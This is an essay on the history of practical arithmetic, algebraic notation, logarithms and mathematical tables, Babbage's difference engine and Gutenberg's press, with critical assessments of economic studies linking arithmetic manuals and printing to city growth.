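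Counting boards and Roman numerals stayed in use partly because they worked. A shopkeeper who mostly added and subtracted whole numbers gained little from two years of schooling in written calculation, and people who couldn't write couldn't use it at all. Even Italian merchants kept their counting boards and Roman numerals, and some used a different set of numerals for each currency in the same accounts. Adam Ries, the most successful German author of arithmetic books, taught both the counting board and written calculation in a manual of 1522 that had gone through at least 113 editions by 1656. His earlier book, which covered only the counting board, never had a second edition.

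The new figures also met some resistance. In 1299 the Florentine guild of money changers forbade its members to keep accounts in them, perhaps because a dishonest clerk could easily turn a 0 into a 6 or a 9.

The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis thinks the idea of a contest won by the better notation is wrong. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, he compares it to claiming that Facebook is the best possible social medium. People choose a notation partly because others can read it, so a familiar one can last long after a rival appears. Printing and wider literacy helped change which notation was familiar. Older notations lasted for centuries in the Middle East and South Asia as well as in Europe, according to the Arab British Centre's *Numerals and their alternatives in the Middle East and Europe*.

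Knowledge of the new arithmetic also moved mainly with people. Florentine bankers dominated international finance in fourteenth-century Bruges, but the first practical arithmetic manual did not appear there until 1569. Local merchants could watch the Florentines do business for generations without learning how they calculated. German merchants learned by going to Venice as teenagers, and about half the arithmetic masters in sixteenth-century Antwerp had German names. Danna suggests that Italian bankers may have guarded their methods, or that merchants of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading cities, may have been reluctant to copy foreigners. There is only anecdotal evidence for either explanation.

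### From recipes to letters

Abacus masters also taught algebra, and al-Khwarizmi's best-known problem shows what it looked like before symbols. The task is to find the root when a square and ten of its roots make thirty-nine. The solution is a recipe that starts by halving the number of roots, which gives 5. Multiplying 5 by itself gives 25, and adding 39 gives 64. The root of 64 is 8, and subtracting the 5 leaves 3. This is correct because the square is 9 and ten roots are 30, which add up to 39.

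In letters, the problem is x² + bx = c. Adding (b/2)² to both sides makes the left side a perfect square:

(x + b/2)² = c + (b/2)²

so x = √(c + (b/2)²) − b/2

With b = 10 and c = 39 the answer is again 3, and with b = 6 and c = 40 it is 4, without having to work out the solution from scratch. The French mathematician François Viète made this possible in 1591 by using letters for known numbers as well as unknown ones. René Descartes gave the notation nearly its present form in 1637.

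A careful recipe in words can be as general as a formula, and al-Khwarizmi drew diagrams to prove that his worked. But the verbal recipe doesn't show where the 5 and the 25 come from, whereas two lines of symbols contain both the rule and the reason for it. This matters because masters usually left out the proofs. *The influence of practical arithmetic on the emergence of proto-symbolic algebra* (Danna, 2026) explains that they relied on worked examples to show that a rule was good. Paolo Gherardi's book of 1328 gave fifteen rules for solving equations, some of them false. With letters, a reader can test a rule for all numbers at once by putting the supposed solution back into the equation.

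Letters also cut down the number of rules. A Venetian manuscript of the 1340s has 198 rules. Al-Khwarizmi needed separate procedures for x² + bx = c, x² = bx + c and x² + c = bx, because he didn't allow negative numbers in his equations. Once mathematicians let b and c be negative, one equation covered all three.

Much of the notation came from practical teachers. Johannes Widmann, a German arithmetic master, was the first to print the signs + and −, and the Welsh author Robert Recorde introduced = in 1557.

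### Arithmetic manuals and growing cities

Danna, Iori and Mina (2022), in *A Numerical Revolution*, tried to measure how the new arithmetic affected European economies. They matched 1,054 manuals from 97 cities, dating from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century, with population figures for 815 cities to test whether a city that had manuals in one century grew faster in the next. They used population growth as a proxy for economic growth because there are no income figures for cities in this period. Their comparisons account for a city's starting size and whether it had a printing press, a university, a navigable river or the status of a capital. The simplest comparison also accounts for roads and seaports.

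| Comparison | How much larger a city with at least one manual was after the next century | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Between cities, allowing for country and century | 15% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Within the same city over time | 8% | Could be chance |
| Within the same city, using 97 matched pairs of cities | 11% | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Using distance from a country's first manual | 107% | Significant at the 1% level |

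The results are a little firmer when the researchers count the manuals. Within the same city, 10% more manuals in the second half of one century was associated with a population about 0.8% larger at the end of the next century.

The distance estimate is the main evidence that manuals caused growth. Cities near the place where a country's first manual appeared were more likely to have manuals themselves. If distance had no other effect on growth, the faster growth of nearby cities would have to come from the arithmetic. Danna and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the growth of German cities in the fifteenth century was unrelated to their distance from Regensburg, where the first German manual appeared. The assumption is harder to accept for other countries, where first manuals appeared in cities such as London, Lisbon and Lyon, because towns near these cities had many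 other reasons to grow. The estimate is also suspiciously large, since it implies that manuals more than doubled a city's size relative to one without them. The researchers think the distance measure picks up skills that a count of surviving manuals misses, but it could equally be picking up the effects of trade.

They also repeated the analysis with manuscripts of Ptolemy's astronomy, whose readers knew the same numerals but used them to study the sky. These manuscripts had no positive effect on city growth. That makes it unlikely that learning in general explains the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of arithmetic from that of commerce, because merchants' manuals appeared where there were merchants.

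There is also little early evidence. Only two cities in the data have a manual from the thirteenth century and only nine have one from the fourteenth, while 885 of the 1,054 manuals date from the sixteenth. In his earlier and slightly larger catalogue, Danna couldn't determine where 19 of the 41 fourteenth-century texts came from. A city may also grow by drawing people from its neighbours, and population doesn't directly measure invention. The study makes a modest benefit from practical arithmetic plausible, but I would not put much weight on any of the four percentages.

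### Trade and numeracy

In several places trade clearly came before the arithmetic schools. Lyon's fairs received royal support in the 1460s and attracted Italian bankers. Arithmetic schools then multiplied as local merchants tried to catch up. The Tuscan city of Pistoia justified paying for a school by arguing that merchants and craftsmen couldn't do their business properly without one.

But trade alone was not enough, since Bruges and Lübeck were wealthy ports and had no arithmetic manuals until the sixteenth century. Arithmetic also made new kinds of business practical. A bill of exchange let a merchant pay in one city and have an agent collect in another, in a different currency, without moving coins. Bankers also used these bills to lend at disguised interest, since the Church banned open interest. Partners could split profits into shares as awkward as 3 soldi, 5 denari and 17/23 of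 a denaro. As this business grew, so did demand for people who could do the sums, which paid for more schools.

This is a loop, but it seems to have had a limit. Italian production of manuals grew through the fifteenth century, then levelled off after 1478 at about twelve every five years, even though printing had made them cheaper. Danna compares the pattern to the S-curve of a technique that has reached most of its likely users.

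Mathematics kept improving as masters competed for pupils and salaries by setting one another problems. Each new method gave them a reason to look for harder problems. Scipione dal Ferro, who taught at Bologna, was the first to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q. He told only a few people, probably because a secret method was more useful to him in these contests than a published one. In 1535 one of his pupils used it to challenge Niccolò Tartaglia, who worked out the method for himself and won. Girolamo Cardano, a physician and teacher of arithmetic in Milan, persuaded Tartaglia to share it and promised to keep it secret. Cardano and his pupil Ludovico Ferrari then extended it to all cubic equations and to equations with x⁴. Tartaglia never forgave Cardano for publishing the results in 1545, about thirty years after dal Ferro's discovery.

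## Logarithms and mathematical tables

Letters for numbers let mathematicians state a rule once for every case, but somebody still had to do the arithmetic. Astronomers around 1600 spent weeks at a time multiplying and dividing long numbers. In 1614 the Scottish landowner John Napier published a way to replace most of that work with addition and subtraction, using numbers he called logarithms. Logarithms are a clear case of mathematics saving labour for people who produce more mathematics and science.

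### Multiplying by adding

In its modern form, the logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 100 is 10², and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 10⁵, and 5 is 2 + 3. Numbers in between have logarithms with decimals, and the same rule holds for them:

log(xy) = log x + log y

Division becomes subtraction in the same way, and to find a square root a person halves the logarithm.

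Suppose an astronomer has to multiply 4,786,235 by 7,293,864. In longhand, each of the seven digits in one number has to multiply each of the seven in the other, which makes 49 single-digit products. These form seven lines, from 19,144,940 (for the 4) to 33,503,645 (for the 7), which the astronomer shifts into place and adds. The answer is 34,910,147,162,040, provided there was no slip on the way. With a table of logarithms to seven decimal places, the work looks like this:

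| Step | Number | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the first number | 4,786,235 | 6.6799940 |
| Look up the second number | 7,293,864 | 6.8629577 |
| Add the logarithms | | 13.5429517 |
| Look up the sum in reverse | 34,910,150,000,000 | 13.5429517 |

The 6 before the decimal point only shows that a number has seven digits, and the 13 shows that the answer has fourteen. Logarithms saved a little less work than it seems, because seven-place tables usually listed only five-figure numbers. To find the logarithm of 4,786,235, a reader looked up 47,862 and 47,863 and calculated the value 35 hundredths of the way from the first entry to the second.

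The answer is correct to seven figures, but logarithms with fewer decimal places give rougher results. *Intro To Logarithms After The Meltdown* (2009) gives the four-place logarithms of 3,157 and 24,551 as 3.4993 and 4.3901. Their sum, 7.8894, is the logarithm of about 77,520,000, while the exact product is 77,507,507. That error is small enough for an engineer but too large for a banker who had to account for every coin.

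### Napier's table and Briggs's improvement

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had already replaced multiplications with additions of sines and cosines, as *Astrometry during the past 2000 years* (2011) explains, but the method was awkward for division and roots. Jost Bürgi, a clockmaker who calculated for the observatory at Kassel in Germany, found a better method. According to *The star catalogue of Wilhelm IV, Landgraf von Hessen-Kassel* (2021), he invented a form of logarithms independently, and probably before Napier. But he didn't publish his table until 1620, so hardly anyone else benefited from it before then.

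Napier's book had 90 pages of tables covering the sine of every angle from 0° to 89°59′, in steps of a sixtieth of a degree. *A cute proof that makes e natural* (2025) points out that he tabulated sines because navigators and astronomers often had to multiply them. Napier did not think in powers of 10, so moving a number's decimal point one place changed its logarithm by about 23,026,000.

Henry Briggs, professor of geometry at Gresham College in London, travelled to Scotland in 1615 to discuss logarithms with John Napier. They agreed on a scale on which the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 10 is 1. The logarithms of 5, 50 and 500 on this scale are 0.69897, 1.69897 and 2.69897, so one table entry serves for all three, much as the digit 5 does in place-value notation. Briggs published the logarithms of the first thousand whole numbers in 1617 and of 30,000 numbers in 1624, to 14 decimal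 places.

He got them by taking square roots repeatedly, 54 times in the case of 10, according to *Egyptian multiplication and some of its ramifications* (2019). This works because the logarithm of a number very close to 1 is almost proportional to the amount by which the number exceeds 1. After ten square roots, 10 has shrunk to 1.0022511 and 2 to 1.0006771. The logarithm of 2 is therefore roughly 0.0006771 ÷ 0.0022511, or 0.3008. The true value is 0.3010.

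Later mathematics made this far cheaper. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler showed how to get from one logarithm to another in *Institutiones calculi differentialis cum eius usu in analysi finitorum ac doctrina serierum* (1755, in a 2019 translation). His example is

log 101 = log 99 + 0.8685890 × (1/100 + 1/(3 × 100³) + …)

With a more exact multiplier, the two terms shown give ten correct decimals. The study of logarithms contributed to the calculus, which in turn made logarithms easier to compute, a small example of self-reinforcing progress. The easier computation had less practical effect than one might expect because most publishers of tables copied the old ones and dropped some decimals.

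Logarithms can also be marked off as lengths. Around 1620 Edmund Gunter, Briggs's colleague at Gresham College, marked a ruler so that the distance from 1 to each number was proportional to its logarithm. On such a ruler a metre long, 2 is 30.1 centimetres from the start and 3 is 47.7 centimetres. Adding these lengths gives 77.8 centimetres, the position of 6, which is the product of 2 and 3. Gunter's users added the lengths with a pair of dividers. William Oughtred, an English clergyman, soon laid two scales side by side so that one could slide along the other. This slide rule gave answers in seconds, though only to about three figures, and engineers relied on it until the 1970s.

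### Kepler's tables and Laplace's remark

The German astronomer Johannes Kepler came across Napier's work in 1617, according to the University of Cambridge's *Kepler and Mathematical Techniques*. Napier had not yet explained how he made his tables, so Kepler worked out his own by a new geometrical method. He used them for the *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627, from which a reader could calculate a planet's position at any past or future time.

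The difficult step was an equation that Kepler had found himself:

E − e sin E = M

M is the angle the planet would have covered at a constant speed, e describes how stretched its orbit is, and E is the angle that determines its actual position. No simple formula gives E from M, so Kepler tabulated the results in advance. The University of Cambridge's *Kepler and Astronomical Tables* explains that he used logarithms to do this. The Open University notes that he worked on the tables for 26 years, but he had logarithms for only about the last ten. He had used ordinary arithmetic to discover that planets move in ellipses well before then.

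Logarithms may have helped Kepler with a later discovery, that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. If both are measured relative to the Earth's, the logarithm of the year is one and a half times the logarithm of the distance. Jupiter, for example, has a year of 11.86 Earth years and is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the logarithms of these numbers are 1.074 and 0.716. Kepler dated the discovery to the spring of 1618, about a year after he first saw Napier's book and before he had made his own tables. The claim in *Analytic Methods for Perturbative Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) that he found the law only after logarithms had become part of his routine therefore seems too strong.

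In an often-quoted passage of his *Exposition du système du monde*, the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that logarithms cut the work of several months to a few days and so double, "si l'on peut ainsi dire" (so to speak), the life of astronomers. He added that they spare astronomers the errors and tedium of long calculations.

Laplace measured neither figure, but the two are compatible if calculation took up about half of an astronomer's time. Doing that half twenty times faster would nearly double the work an astronomer could finish. Even instant arithmetic would only double it, because observing and thinking would take as long as before.

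### De Prony's number factory

As more people relied on tables, mistakes in them mattered more. Navigators could find their longitude by measuring the angle between the Moon and a star and comparing it with a table of the Moon's predicted positions. The Moon moves against the stars by only about half a degree an hour, so an error of one sixtieth of a degree in the table could put a ship some 50 kilometres from where its captain thought it was. Copying also spread mistakes. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, explains that Briggs's tables and those of his Dutch successor Adriaan Vlacq had many errors, and that most later seven-place tables came from Vlacq's.

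Revolutionary France made the largest attempt to calculate the tables afresh. The new metric system divided a right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, so the government needed new trigonometric tables, and in 1793 it gave the job to the engineer Gaspard de Prony. Prony said that Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* gave him the idea of making logarithms the way a factory makes pins. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a group who knew calculus worked out starting values, and the largest group only had to add and subtract.

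The workers used the method of differences. The formula x² + x + 41, for example, gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 as x goes from 0 to 4. The gaps between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. The next gap is therefore 10 and the next value is 71, found with two additions and no multiplication. Logarithms are less regular, but taking the gaps between the gaps, and repeating this a few more times, gives numbers that barely change over a short stretch. The workers could fill in that stretch by addition before they needed a new starting value.

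Roegel checked the pay records and thinks there were never more than 20 or 25 of these human computers, though de Prony later recalled employing 150 to 200. Roegel's arithmetic supports the lower figure: the project needed some 400,000 values, each worked out twice, and 16 people doing 100 a day could finish in 500 days. He also suspects that only two or three of the computers were hairdressers who had lost their work when the Revolution changed the fashion in hair, though this is popularly told of the whole group.

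The team finished in about three years, and the results filled 17 large volumes, in two handwritten copies. The printer had set more than 500 pages when the collapse of the French paper currency ruined the contract. In 1819 the British government considered sharing the cost, but it wanted the old 90-degree system, which would have meant redoing much of the work. France gave up the project in the 1830s. The manuscripts helped to check a few other tables, but a navigator in Bristol or an astronomer in Berlin got almost nothing from them, because consulting them required a trip to Paris.

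### Babbage's unfinished engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage realised that a machine could do the work of de Prony's largest group. He presented the idea to the Astronomical Society of London in 1822. In his design for a "difference engine", columns of toothed wheels held a value and its differences, and turning a handle added each column to the next. People also made mistakes when copying results and setting them in type, as *Scientists in silico?* (2017) notes, so Babbage wanted the engine to print its own tables.

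The government paid about £17,000 towards it. In 1832 Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, completed a small working section, but the two men fell out over money and Clement stopped work the following year. Babbage had meanwhile become more interested in a general-purpose calculating machine, but he died in 1871 without completing a full-size version of either.

The loop broke here because of money and management, since the design was sound. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard had a smaller difference engine working by 1853, and the British government used a copy of it to calculate part of a set of life-expectancy tables. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of an engine Babbage designed in the 1840s, and it worked. But neither the Scheutz machines nor Babbage's plans did much to change how people made tables in the nineteenth century. *Astrometry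 during the past 2000 years* puts the end of logarithms in astronomy at about 1950, more than 300 years after Napier. For most of that time astronomers calculated much as Kepler had, so logarithms gave them one very large gain in speed followed by a long plateau.

### Instrument makers and the Industrial Revolution

Tables were part of a wider trade in practical mathematics, which included textbooks, lessons and measuring instruments. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, argue that this trade helped Britain industrialise. Teachers and instrument makers served navigators, gunners and surveyors, and in doing so built up a large workforce that could cut metal accurately.

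In a 2020 working paper, Kelly and Ó Gráda counted 1,827 titles on applied mathematics that appeared in English between the 1520s and the 1740s, 99 of them listed under logarithms. The number of new titles rose from hardly any in the mid-sixteenth century to more than 100 per decade in the mid-seventeenth. Much of this increase may reflect the growth of printing, since the number of books printed in England grew about thirtyfold over a similar period. Output of both mathematical titles and books overall levelled off in the early eighteenth century.

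Kelly and Ó Gráda's evidence on instruments is more striking. Eighteenth-century England had a third of France's population but at least three times as many known instrument makers. The count relies mostly on museum pieces, which tend to be expensive, so it probably misses many English makers of the cheap instruments that sailors and surveyors wore out. The paper also finds that clocks and angle-measuring instruments both became about 100,000 times more accurate in 350 years, though its introduction gives the gain as 10,000-fold. The larger figure is equivalent to a little over 3% a year, which was very fast for the time. Kelly and Ó Gráda describe the improvement as steady, which suggests exponential growth at a constant percentage rate, whereas the singularity reading needs a rising rate.

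These skills then spread to heavier industry. Early cotton-spinning machines had gears and rollers much like those in a clock, and in 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers. Later, engineers adapted the precise screws and scales of astronomical instruments to machines for cutting iron. Flattening a square foot of iron by hand cost 12 shillings, but a planing machine could do it for a penny, 1/144 of the price.

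Babbage's failed attempt to build a difference engine helped improve machine tools. Joseph Whitworth, who had cut gears for the engine as a young man, set up his own business in Manchester in 1833. At the time, his workers thought accuracy to a sixteenth of an inch was close to perfect. By the 1850s his machines were accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch, and he had become the world's leading maker of machine tools. In 1855 the president of the Royal Society said that Britain had recovered the money it spent on Babbage's engine many times over through better tools.

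It is harder to say how much of this was due to mathematics. Kelly, Ó Gráda and the economic historian Joel Mokyr found that English counties with more skilled mechanics in the late eighteenth century had more industrial employment in 1831. Those counties may have had other advantages, and skilled mechanics did not necessarily know any trigonometry. There is better evidence that metalworking skill mattered than that calculation did. Kelly and Ó Gráda deny that instrument making was "the cause" of the Industrial Revolution. Works in Progress' *How mathematics built the modern world* (2023) goes further and calls mathematics the "cornerstone" of the Industrial Revolution, but France is a difficulty for that view. French science largely surpassed English science in the eighteenth century, yet French astronomers had to order their most ambitious instruments from London.

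## Gutenberg's press in Europe

Astronomers all over Europe could use Napier's logarithms because a printer could make hundreds of copies of his 90 pages of figures. A scribe would have needed weeks for each copy and made new mistakes every time. Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, made such copying possible around 1450 with a press that printed from reusable metal letters. Printers in China and Korea had used movable type earlier, but Gutenberg's method spread across Europe, reaching 205 cities by 1500.

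### How the press worked and what it cost

The hardest part was making the letters. In the method that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter on the end of a steel punch and hammered it into a piece of softer copper. He fitted the stamped copper, called a matrix, into a small adjustable mould and poured in molten metal, which cooled into a piece of type. One matrix could produce thousands of matching pieces. The metal, a mixture of lead, tin and antimony, kept its shape as it cooled and was hard enough to withstand the press.

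A compositor arranged the type into pages and locked them in a frame. Pressmen dabbed the type with an oil-based ink, because the water-based ink that scribes used didn't stick well to metal. They laid a damp sheet of paper on top and pulled a bar to screw a flat plate down onto the sheet. The screw came from the wine press, and paper mills had reached Germany about 60 years before Gutenberg's press.

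Setting a page in type costs the same whether the printer wants one copy or a thousand. Suppose it costs 60 pence, that paper and presswork add a penny per copy, and that a scribe charges 13 pence to write out the same page. Printing and hand copying then cost the same at five copies. At 300 copies each printed page costs 1.2 pence, and at 600 it costs 1.1. A printer therefore gets nearly all of the saving from the first few hundred copies, and after that the main concern is whether the rest will sell.

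Early printers seem to have worked within these limits. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* collects more than 250 print runs recorded in documents of the time. In 1472 a bishop asked the pope to help two printers in Rome whose workshop was filling up with unsold books. He listed 37 of their print runs, nearly all of 275 copies. In 1489 a printer in Valencia agreed to make 400 copies of a popular romance, and seven weeks later a second contract raised the number to 715 to meet demand. By the 1490s the recorded print runs averaged more than 870 copies, but many of these were unusually large orders from churches and governments.

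Starting a printing business was expensive. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) puts the price of a full set of equipment at between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages for a printer who couldn't make type. Few people could make it, because the alloy and the casting method were trade secrets. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take the press apart so that the heirs couldn't learn from it. The first known printed instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*. Until then, people learned the method mainly from those who already knew it. Almost all the printers who set up presses before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices.

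### More books at lower prices

Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated that Western Europe's book output grew by about 1% a year on average between the sixth and eighteenth centuries. Our World in Data quotes their estimate that the region produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than scribes had copied in the whole fourteenth century. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, which uses the same data, the doubling time of output falls from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it, equivalent to a rise in annual growth from about 0.7% to 1.6%. However, the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so it is hard to tell a lasting rise in the growth rate from a single large jump after 1450.

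The totals are also rough. Buringh and Van Zanden had to correct their manuscript figures heavily for lost books and uneven survival. For printed books, they multiplied the number of known editions by a guess at the typical print run. Estimates made this way range from 8 million to more than 20 million copies for the fifteenth century. Even 8 million is large compared with the roughly 11 million books scribes had copied in the previous thousand years, though some of the printed items were single sheets.

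Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, or a little over 2% a year. Dittmar cites Dutch data for this, and English data that show a fall of three-quarters by 1530, though the English series has only 32 prices from before 1450. Estimates of what happened next differ more. In the Dutch data, prices only halved again over the following three centuries. But in a 2019 article for LSE, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report that prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or 1.7% after allowing for differences in content, format and illustration. Over a hundred years, those rates reduce a price by 91% and 82%. According to Conversable Economist, a blog that discusses their work, the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's.

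Much of this printing was religious rather than technical. The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin estimated that about 45% of the books printed before 1501 were religious and about 10% scientific. Single sheets were probably even more often religious. In 1499 and 1500 the monastery of Montserrat in Spain printed 7,291 copies of books and nearly 190,000 indulgences, certificates that reduced a soul's punishment for sin. Religious printing could still help technology indirectly, because it gave people cheap texts for learning to read and gave printers a steady income.

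### Identical copies and reliable copies

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing changed what scholars could do with books as well as how many they owned. One reason was that printed copies were nearly identical. If every scribe adds 20 mistakes, a text that has passed through ten scribes has about 200, and another manuscript of the same work has a different 200. Copies of a printed edition shared page numbers, diagrams and most of their mistakes. A reader in Kraków could tell a reader in Paris exactly where a mistake was, and the printer could issue one list of corrections for the whole edition.

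Printers and authors could also collect corrections from readers and put them in the next edition. Abraham Ortelius, a mapmaker in Antwerp, published an atlas in 1570 and asked readers to send him better information. Many did, and the atlas had gone through at least 28 editions by his death in 1598. Readers of manuscripts could correct their own copies, but the corrections rarely reached other copies.

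Eisenstein's third mechanism was comparison. In August 1563 Tycho Brahe, aged 16, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other. He owned printed copies of the old tables based on Ptolemy and the newer ones based on Copernicus, so he could check both against what he saw. The old tables were wrong by about a month and the new ones by several days. He decided that astronomy needed better observations, and spent most of his life making them. Before printing, a student would have been lucky to have access to one reliable set.

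Adrian Johns disputed much of this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that people had to make early printed books trustworthy, because printing alone did not make them reliable. Printers often corrected pages while the press was running and bound old and new sheets together, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. Printers also pirated books. Within months of Galileo's 1610 report on his telescope observations, a printer in Frankfurt issued an unauthorised version with crude pictures of the Moon. Readers had to judge a book by the reputation of its printer and bookseller, and printers' guilds and official licensers tried to police the trade. Brahe even built his own press and paper mill.

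In 2002 Eisenstein replied in the *American Historical Review* that Johns was comparing early printing with modern printing, when the useful comparison was with manuscripts. Copies of the First Folio differ in small ways, but far less than handwritten copies of a long work usually did. She had never claimed that printers made no errors. In her view, a printed list of errors was something new, because it corrected hundreds of scattered copies at once.

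Eisenstein is more convincing about copying, but Johns is right that a press doesn't make people use it carefully. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. That mistake was easy to spot, but publishers of logarithm tables reprinted much less obvious ones for two centuries. Printing also spread claims that were wrong from the start. An almanac of 1499 listed a gathering of planets in Pisces for February 1524, and astrologers took it as a warning of a great flood. By the end of that month, more than a hundred printed works had discussed the danger, and no such flood had come.

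### Whether cities with presses grew faster

Dittmar provides the best-known evidence that printing helped the economy. Like Danna and colleagues, he used population in place of the missing income figures. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually by offering work. According to his summary, cities that had a press by 1500 grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities.

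His comparison group consists of cities that had no press by 1500. Cities with presses were unusually large, so he allowed for population as well as for ports, navigable rivers, Roman origins, universities, capitals and the security of property. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the previous century. His main estimates for 1500 to 1600 vary a great deal:

| Comparison | How much more cities with presses grew | Strength of the result |
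|---|---|---|
| 135 cities with presses and 319 without, no adjustments | 22% | Not tested |
| Allowing for size, location and institutions | 21% | Significant at the 1% level |
| 202 cities with records from 1300 to 1800 | 40% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Using distance from Mainz | 78% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Ports only | 300% | Significant at the 1% level |
| Cities that were not ports | 11% | Could be chance |

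Dittmar calculated growth in natural logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. The distance estimate is 0.58 in logarithms, and the headline figure of 60% may come from reading this number as a percentage. His conclusion gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points, which is a fairer summary.

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, much as the study of arithmetic manuals used distance from a country's first manual. Gutenberg's former apprentices carried the secret of casting type with them, and cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. For each 2.7-fold increase in distance from Mainz, the chance of having a press by 1500 fell by about 6 percentage points, and growth in the next century fell by about 3%. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 6-point fall accounts for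 the whole 3%, and going from no chance of a press to certainty would add about 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or 0.5, to the logarithm of a city's population. Dittmar's unrounded figures give 0.58.

As with the arithmetic manuals, trade could bias the estimate. Mainz is on the Rhine, one of Europe's busiest trade routes, and if trade or anything else caused just one of those 3 percentage points, the estimate would fall by a third. Dittmar answers that distance from Mainz had no significant connection with growth between 1400 and 1500, before presses could have mattered. But his estimate for that century is a fall of about 5% for the same increase in distance, larger than the 3% he found after printing. It isn't statistically significant because it is much less precise, so the lack of a clear earlier pattern is rather weak support for the method.

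He also repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, the town where Martin Luther began the Reformation. None gave a significant result. Some of the estimates are extreme (the one for Paris is −14.25 in logarithms), mostly because distance from those cities is a poor predictor of which cities had a press. As a better check, he allowed for distance from Wittenberg in the Mainz calculation. The result hardly changed, which makes it less likely that he was measuring the effect of Protestantism.

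The advantage was also concentrated in a few places. The table's figure for ports comes from only 16 ports with presses and 29 without. Italy and Germany had 61 of the 135 printing cities in the simple comparison, but cities with presses grew only 2% more than the others in Italy and 4% more in Germany. Printing cities kept their lead after 1600, but it is not clear from the sample of 202 cities that the lead continued to widen.

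Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. That estimate assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them, which is a strong assumption because cities grew by attracting migrants. The evidence makes it likely that a press helped a trading port grow, but it is much less informative about printing's effect on Europe as a whole.

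### Why the effect is missing from national figures

In a 2001 working paper, *The Secret History of the Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Gregory Clark looked for an effect of printing on the whole economy and found none. Printing made book production much more efficient, but books were a tiny part of what people bought. If a country spends a thousandth of its income on books and their price falls by two-thirds, it saves less than 0.07% of its income. Spread over 50 years, that is a little over a thousandth of a percentage point a year, far too little to show up in any estimate of medieval output.

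This calculation counts only the saving on books, not what readers gained by using them. A merchant who avoids a bad loan because of a one-shilling manual may gain far more than a shilling, and that gain appears under trade. Dittmar set out to measure this wider effect, so his results do not contradict Clark's. Joel Mokyr, who ranks the press among the most important inventions for reducing access costs, also thinks its effect on the whole economy was small. If Europe's growth rate rose because of the press in printing's first century, the rise was too small or too local for anyone to have found it in the national figures.

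### Arithmetic books and competing printers

Ports may have gained most because their merchants had the most use for arithmetic. The first known printed mathematics book appeared in Treviso, near Venice, in 1478. Its author called it "very helpful to all who have to do with that commercial art" and wrote that young men hoping to go into trade had often asked him for it. Like the handwritten manuals of the abacus schools, it taught through worked problems. In 1519 Gaspar Nicolas, who wrote the first Portuguese arithmetic book, said Portugal needed one for its trade with India, Persia and Ethiopia.

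Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. A merchant using this system records every transaction twice, so an error shows up when the two sets of entries don't balance. Other manuals had tables of interest, tariffs and transport costs, so readers didn't have to calculate them. Printers had issued hundreds of such manuals by 1550. Growth in the total then slowed to about 1% a year by the late sixteenth century.

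In *New media, competition and growth* (2015), Dittmar found that a city's growth was more closely related to the printing of business manuals than to the printing of other kinds of book. People in successful cities may simply have wanted more manuals, so he needed a cause of increased printing that was unrelated to the local economy. He used the deaths of printers, which are unlikely to be connected with how well local merchants were doing. When the owner of a printing firm died, the firm's output fell sharply, but rivals moved in, and competition and total output in the city rose and stayed higher.

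Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, used the same method to study business manuals and Protestant books together, and found that printers facing more competition printed more of both. In their LSE article, they report that book prices fell by 25% when one more firm entered a city. The press was the same whether a city had one printer or five, so the price readers paid depended heavily on how many firms were competing. Local competition mattered because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp. Sending them about 360 kilometres from Lyon to Poitiers, for example, added 20% to their price.

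Dittmar thinks printing probably did less for industrial technology than for commerce, because industrial techniques still spread mainly through the movement of skilled workers. Type-casting spread this way. In its first century, printing therefore contributed to economic growth most clearly through arithmetic and accounting, and only indirectly through better machines.

### Cheaper books and science

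Printing may also have changed who went into science. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker, according to Dittmar and Seabold. Professors' pay rose sharply after presses arrived, most of all in subjects such as astronomy, anatomy and medicine, and universities began to offer more courses in them. But the main Italian cities got presses within a few years of one another, so it is hard to separate the effect of printing from other changes in Italy at the time.

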